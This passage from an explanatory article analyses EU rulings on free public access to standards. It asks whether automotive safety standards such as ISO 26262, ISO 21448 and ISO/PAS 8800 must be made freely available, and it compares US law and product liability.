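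The judgment makes T-631/24 harder for ISO and IEC to argue, because the higher court has now said that public access can prevail over the rights of an international standards body that the EU neither directs nor funds. ISO and IEC could still point out that the tobacco directive makes its test methods mandatory, while harmonised standards are formally voluntary. But that distinction would help them little, because the 2024 judgment treated harmonised toy standards as law too.

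### Who pays?

The Court of Justice of the European Union said that the EU must bear the cost of creating free access to the official version of international standards where EU legislation imposes obligations through them to protect interests such as health. It added that this applies in particular where intellectual property rights protect the standards. This suggests that the cost can include a licence fee as well as the running of a website. The Court did not say how to calculate a fee, or whether a standards body can demand compensation for lost sales.

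The EU could license the texts for reading only, or buy them out, as France and the Netherlands have done with some standards. It could also stop referring to standards it cannot afford to open. Or it could change copyright law, though this is unattractive if standards bodies respond by producing less. According to Soroiu, Gérardy fears that compensating every rights holder behind every referenced standard could be prohibitively expensive. The number of rights is hard to estimate, because standards refer to other standards and some depend on patents. A reader who gets one document for free may find that its test method is in another that is still for sale.

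The Court's answer also gives the Commission a reason to hesitate before citing a standard. If each citation costs the Commission money, it may prefer to write the technical rules itself.

### The October 2026 proposal

The Commission's plan to replace the standardisation regulation would turn the judgments into legislation. In March 2026 Guillaume Roty, who heads the Commission's standards policy unit, had already said that one aim was to implement them. He said standards "should be public, free, and accessible", according to EESC's *Standardisation framework hearing 3 March 2026 highlights* (2026). This goes further than the Court has, since its judgments cover only standards with legal effects in the EU.

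The proposal reached the Dutch government on 6 October 2026 as COM(2026) 780, according to 1848.nl's *Fiche* (2026). It would guarantee businesses, authorities, civil society groups and citizens free access to standards "developed under EU law" through dedicated repositories, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). A repository would improve on the 2024 judgment by removing the need to file a request and wait for an answer.

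How much the repositories would hold depends on what "developed under EU law" means. The phrase clearly covers a harmonised standard that CEN writes at the Commission's request, but it fits the tobacco standards poorly, because ISO developed them on its own and EU law only refers to them. In their reaction to the proposal, small-business groups use a wider phrase, "referenced standards". If the final text adopted the narrower meaning, the EU would still have to provide free access to the tobacco standards under the April judgment, but readers might have to request them.

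Adach lists access to standards, and its effect on the use of international standards in EU rules, among the problems behind the revision. Orgalim, which represents Europe's technology industries, wants harmonised standards to stay closely aligned with international ones and asks for a "financially viable" solution on access. It also calls for a system to collect data on where harmonised standards originate. Without such data, it would be hard to estimate what the EU would owe ISO and IEC.

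Three small-business groups, SBS, SMEunited and the builders' confederation EBC, warned two days after the proposal that free availability would create extra costs for parts of the system, as EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) reports. Construction alone has around 600 harmonised standards. The groups want "robust and sustainable funding", and they do not want free access to be paid for by cutting support for small firms' experts on technical committees. They are asking for funding for the whole system, which is not quite the same as compensating standards bodies for lost sales, because a payment to ISO or DIN would not necessarily help builders attend committee meetings.

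The same groups object to using common specifications except as a last resort. These are technical rules that the Commission adopts itself when suitable standards are missing, and the proposal would keep them as a fallback. They are free to read from the start because the EU publishes them as its own law. If the Commission has to pay for access to other people's standards, it may be more tempted to use common specifications than small firms would like.

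## Do the rulings on free access reach the car standards?

The Court of Justice has given people a right to read standards that have legal effects in the EU, including some of ISO's. After the cigarette judgment, Clarke-Williams (2026) reported in *ISO standards that underpin EU law must be free to access* that ISO might have to make many of its standards free. Whether the car standards are among them depends on how vehicle law uses each one, and sometimes on the wording of a single clause.

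### Four ways a standard can matter in law

A harmonised standard has legal effects through the presumption of conformity, as the toy standards did.

A legal act can also make a standard binding by naming it. The tobacco directive names ISO's test methods, so a laboratory that measures tar another way is not applying the directive.

Other rules name a standard only as an example, with a phrase like "e.g.", or leave it to a guidance document to name one. In theory, a manufacturer with a better method can then ignore the standard.

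Finally, a standard can matter even if no legislation mentions it. When a car injures someone, a court may ask what a careful manufacturer would have done, and an industry standard is evidence of that.

| Legal role | ISO 26262 | ISO 21448 | ISO/PAS 8800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | No | No | No |
| Binding reference | Only for what assessors must know | Same, but in its old PAS form | No |
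| Example or guidance | Yes, for judging simulation tools | Possible | Proposed |
| Evidence in a liability case | Yes | Probably | Probably |

### EU type approval

Under EU vehicle law, an authority checks each vehicle type against technical rules in EU and UN regulations before anyone can sell it. This system, called type approval, doesn't use the presumption of conformity that made the toy standards so hard to avoid.

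Regulation 2019/2144, the main EU law on vehicle safety, mentions none of the three ISO documents. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, which sets the detailed rules for fully automated vehicles, mentions two. Under its rules, the people who assess a manufacturer's safety concept "shall in particular be competent as auditor/assessor for ISO 26262-2018" and for ISO/PAS 21448.

The word "shall" makes this binding on the authorities that choose the assessors, but it doesn't require manufacturers to follow either standard. Manufacturers' duties are in the regulation, where anyone can read them for free. For instance, a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. The regulation also suggests a benchmark of one death per ten million hours of operation, though manufacturers may justify a different measure. It has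 its own definitions of functional safety and of "operational safety", which is roughly the same as SOTIF.

ISO 26262 appears again in the regulation's part on simulation. Manufacturers may use simulated driving as some of their evidence, but they have to consider how an error in a simulation tool would affect people. The regulation describes its approach as "derived from ISO 26262" and gives the standard's severity classes as an example of how to grade the consequences. It doesn't reprint the classes, so readers have to find them elsewhere.

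The reference to SOTIF is out of date. ISO had replaced the PAS with a full standard two months before the Commission adopted the regulation. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the same annex in March 2026, mainly to accommodate automated valet parking, but did not change the clause on assessors. A reader who won a right to the document named in the law would therefore get the old PAS and still have to buy the much longer standard that engineers now use. The Commission also didn't add ISO/PAS 8800 to the clause, although ISO had published it fifteen months earlier.

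### The UN rules

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers and controls its speed on motorway-type roads for long periods without the driver's input. The EU makes Regulation 157 compulsory for such systems through a list in Regulation 2019/2144. The trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International points out that Regulation 157 explicitly refers to ISO 26262 but does not require its use. As in the EU regulation, the reference concerns the assessors' competence.

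The magazine then overstates what ISO 26262 covers by suggesting that following it will ensure compliance with the UN regulation. The standard deals with malfunctions, but the regulation also sets requirements for how the system drives when everything works.

The newest UN rules are broader. On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations, WP.29, adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN Regulation 185 is for countries that use type approval, and a parallel Global Technical Regulation also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Countries have six months to object to a new UN regulation before it takes effect, so Regulation 185 cannot be in force before late December 2026. EU law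 can then use a UN regulation as a requirement for type approval or as an alternative to the EU's own rules, as the European Commission (2025) explains in a proposal on vehicle legislation.

Both texts depend heavily on a safety case, which resembles the assurance argument in ISO/PAS 8800 but covers the whole driving system. Japan's representative told WP.29 in March that the drafts relied more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and the monitoring of cars in use than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an entry on the vehicle-rules tracking site GlobalAutoRegs. Under that approach, an ISO standard is more likely to supply evidence for the safety case than to determine by itself whether a vehicle passes.

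A rule that leaves the method open may increase the influence of the ISO standards, because they are the obvious source for a manufacturer's safety case. But the rule also makes it harder for supporters of free access to argue that the standards are law, because it doesn't require anyone to use them.

The details may come through guidance instead. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes a draft, due for discussion in September 2026, that is meant to help manufacturers and authorities apply both texts in the same way. GlobalAutoRegs also lists a proposal to add nine properties of good data from ISO/PAS 8800, such as completeness and representativeness, to what appears to be UN guidance on AI. If that proposal is adopted, people will be able to read the names of the properties for free but will still have to pay for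 ISO's fuller treatment of them.

### The AI Act mostly leaves cars alone

The EU's AI Act does little to change this, although it regulates high-risk AI and relies on harmonised standards. It puts vehicles on a separate list of products, in Section B of its Annex I, and almost none of its requirements apply directly to products on that list. Instead, the Commission has to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new type approval rules for AI safety components in vehicles. The amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, known as the digital omnibus, kept vehicles on that list.

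The harmonised standards that JTC 21 is writing will therefore not give a carmaker a presumption of conformity for its driving software. The Act also doesn't turn ISO/PAS 8800 into a harmonised standard. The natural way for the Commission to give that document legal force for cars would be to cite it in a vehicle regulation, but the regulation on automated driving doesn't yet cite it.

### Suppose a researcher asks for ISO 26262

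A road safety researcher could ask the Commission for all twelve parts of ISO 26262 under Regulation 1049/2001, the law used in the toy case. No court has ruled on such a request, so what follows is analysis.

Regulation 1049/2001 covers documents that an institution has drawn up or received and still possesses, so the Commission can release the car standards only if it has them. It refused to release the toy standards because of copyright, which implies that it had them, but ISO has no duty to send it the car standards. The Commission probably has a copy anyway. Its interpretation document for the automated driving regulation (European Commission, 2025) names staff from its Joint Research Centre, and it would be hard to explain clauses borrowed from ISO 26262 without reading that standard. If no copy turns up, the Commission can say so, and Regulation 1049/2001 doesn't oblige it to buy one.

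If the Commission has the text, it would normally consult ISO, which would presumably object. The researcher would then need to show an overriding public interest in disclosure, which depends on whether ISO 26262 has legal effects.

The argument for the researcher starts with the April 2026 judgment, which concerned ISO standards that the Commission had neither ordered nor supervised. Regulation 2022/1426 is binding EU law, it names ISO 26262, and it protects people from being killed by driverless vehicles, an interest at least as serious as the one in the cigarette case. A member of the public can't judge whether an authority's assessors are competent in ISO 26262 without knowing what the standard requires. Manufacturers also face practical pressure to follow the standard, because assessors trained in it will tend to look for the work it prescribes, and a manufacturer that does something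 else will have to explain itself to them. The Court gave weight to that kind of pressure in the toy case.

ISO could answer that a cigarette must meet the tobacco standards to be legal, while a car doesn't have to meet ISO 26262. A car that didn't follow the standard could still be approved if it met the regulation's own requirements. The clause on assessors doesn't turn the standard into legislation, much as a law requiring surgeons to be competent in anatomy doesn't turn anatomy textbooks into legislation. The severity classes are only an example. CEN and CENELEC would probably support ISO, since they say the public needs access to "a harmonized standard that produces legal effects", which ISO 26262 is not. Their description is narrower than the judgment, because the tobacco standards got their legal force from a directive that named them, not from harmonisation.

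ISO probably has the better argument for the series as a whole. The Court referred to obligations that EU legislation imposes through international standards, and the only clear one here concerns the training of assessors. The researcher would have a better chance with a narrower request for the severity classes in part 3 and the rules on qualifying tools in part 8, since the regulation borrows from both. The Commission could still reply that manufacturers may grade consequences in another way.

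The same arguments would apply to a request for ISO/PAS 21448, which ISO has already replaced. A request for ISO/PAS 8800 would be the weakest of the three, because the regulation doesn't mention it.

If the Commission changed a few words in the regulation to require manufacturers to develop their systems in accordance with ISO 26262, the standard would be much more like the tobacco methods, and the EU would have to pay for free access to it. That may be a reason for the Commission to keep the reference vague.

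A researcher who won free access to ISO 26262 would still need the manufacturer's hazard analysis to check a particular car. Regulation 2022/1426 treats that analysis as confidential material. The manufacturer keeps it and lets the approval authority inspect it, often at the manufacturer's own engineering site. With only the standard, the researcher could work out what a good analysis should contain but couldn't check the company's analysis against it.

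### The United States

American law gives the public weaker grounds for demanding free access to these three documents, because the federal motor vehicle safety standards don't incorporate any of them. In 2020 the federal regulator, NHTSA, discussed ISO 26262 and SOTIF when it asked for comments on a possible framework for automated driving, but that didn't make either standard binding. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* invited comments on the draft of the new Global Technical Regulation to inform the US government's position, but NHTSA would have to make its own rule before the regulation could bind anyone in the United States.

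Where a US law does incorporate a standard, the public has a strong right to share it. In ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org, three standards publishers sued Public.Resource.Org, one of the groups that later won the European toy case, for posting their standards online. In September 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington held that posting incorporated standards for non-commercial purposes is fair use, which means it doesn't infringe copyright. The judges didn't decide whether a standard loses its copyright when it becomes part of the law. But unlike the European judgments, the ruling clearly lets a private group republish the text.

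In October 2024 a federal judge in Pennsylvania applied similar reasoning to UpCodes, a commercial website, and refused ASTM's request for a preliminary order against it. A bill in Congress, the Pro Codes Act, would instead let publishers keep their copyright in incorporated standards if they put them online for free, even if readers can't download or print them. The bill won a majority in the House in July 2024 but narrowly missed the two-thirds that the fast-track procedure required. Its supporters reintroduced it in 2025.

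None of this would protect someone who posted ISO 26262 on an American website. The fair use ruling depends on incorporation, so that person would need a different defense for the copying.

### Contracts and liability

Carmakers follow ISO 26262 anyway. The German lawyer Ekkehard Helmig explained why in an article on the first edition for the conference organiser IQPC. German legislation requires products to be safe but can't specify in detail how. The Federal Court of Justice expects manufacturers to take every necessary and reasonable safety measure that the state of the art allows when the product goes on sale. The car industry regards ISO 26262 as the state of the art, so Helmig sees a "factual necessity to comply" even though a private organisation wrote it.

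A manufacturer that complies with the standard can still lose in court. Helmig argues that the Federal Court's case law doesn't let companies defend themselves by citing industry customs that lag behind what is technically possible. The standard also relies on assumptions that may be wrong, such as a "representative driver" who is not tired and obeys the traffic rules. A company that follows the standard still has to warn drivers about the remaining risks. A crash victim could therefore use a departure from the standard as evidence against the manufacturer, but could also argue that a fully compliant car was not safe enough.

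Contracts spread the standard through the supply chain. ISO 26262 calls for a "development interface agreement", in which a carmaker and a supplier set out who is responsible for which safety work. Helmig thinks a supplier also has a contractual duty to keep its safety managers independent, so that they don't judge products they helped design. A brake supplier that neglects the standard can therefore owe its customer damages, even though no legislation requires it to follow the standard.

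The access rulings probably don't reach this kind of force, because they depend on an EU act that gives the standard its legal effects. James Elliott Construction was also a private dispute, but the standard in that case was harmonised. Courts rely on medical textbooks and engineering manuals, and few people would say that this obliges the publishers to give them away. That weakens the argument that a standard is effectively law if courts regularly use it to judge manufacturers.

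Victims may soon find it easier to get evidence from manufacturers. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, lets a court order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has a plausible case. That could include the hazard analysis that the researcher couldn't see, but the victim's expert would still have to buy ISO 26262 to tell whether the analysis follows it.
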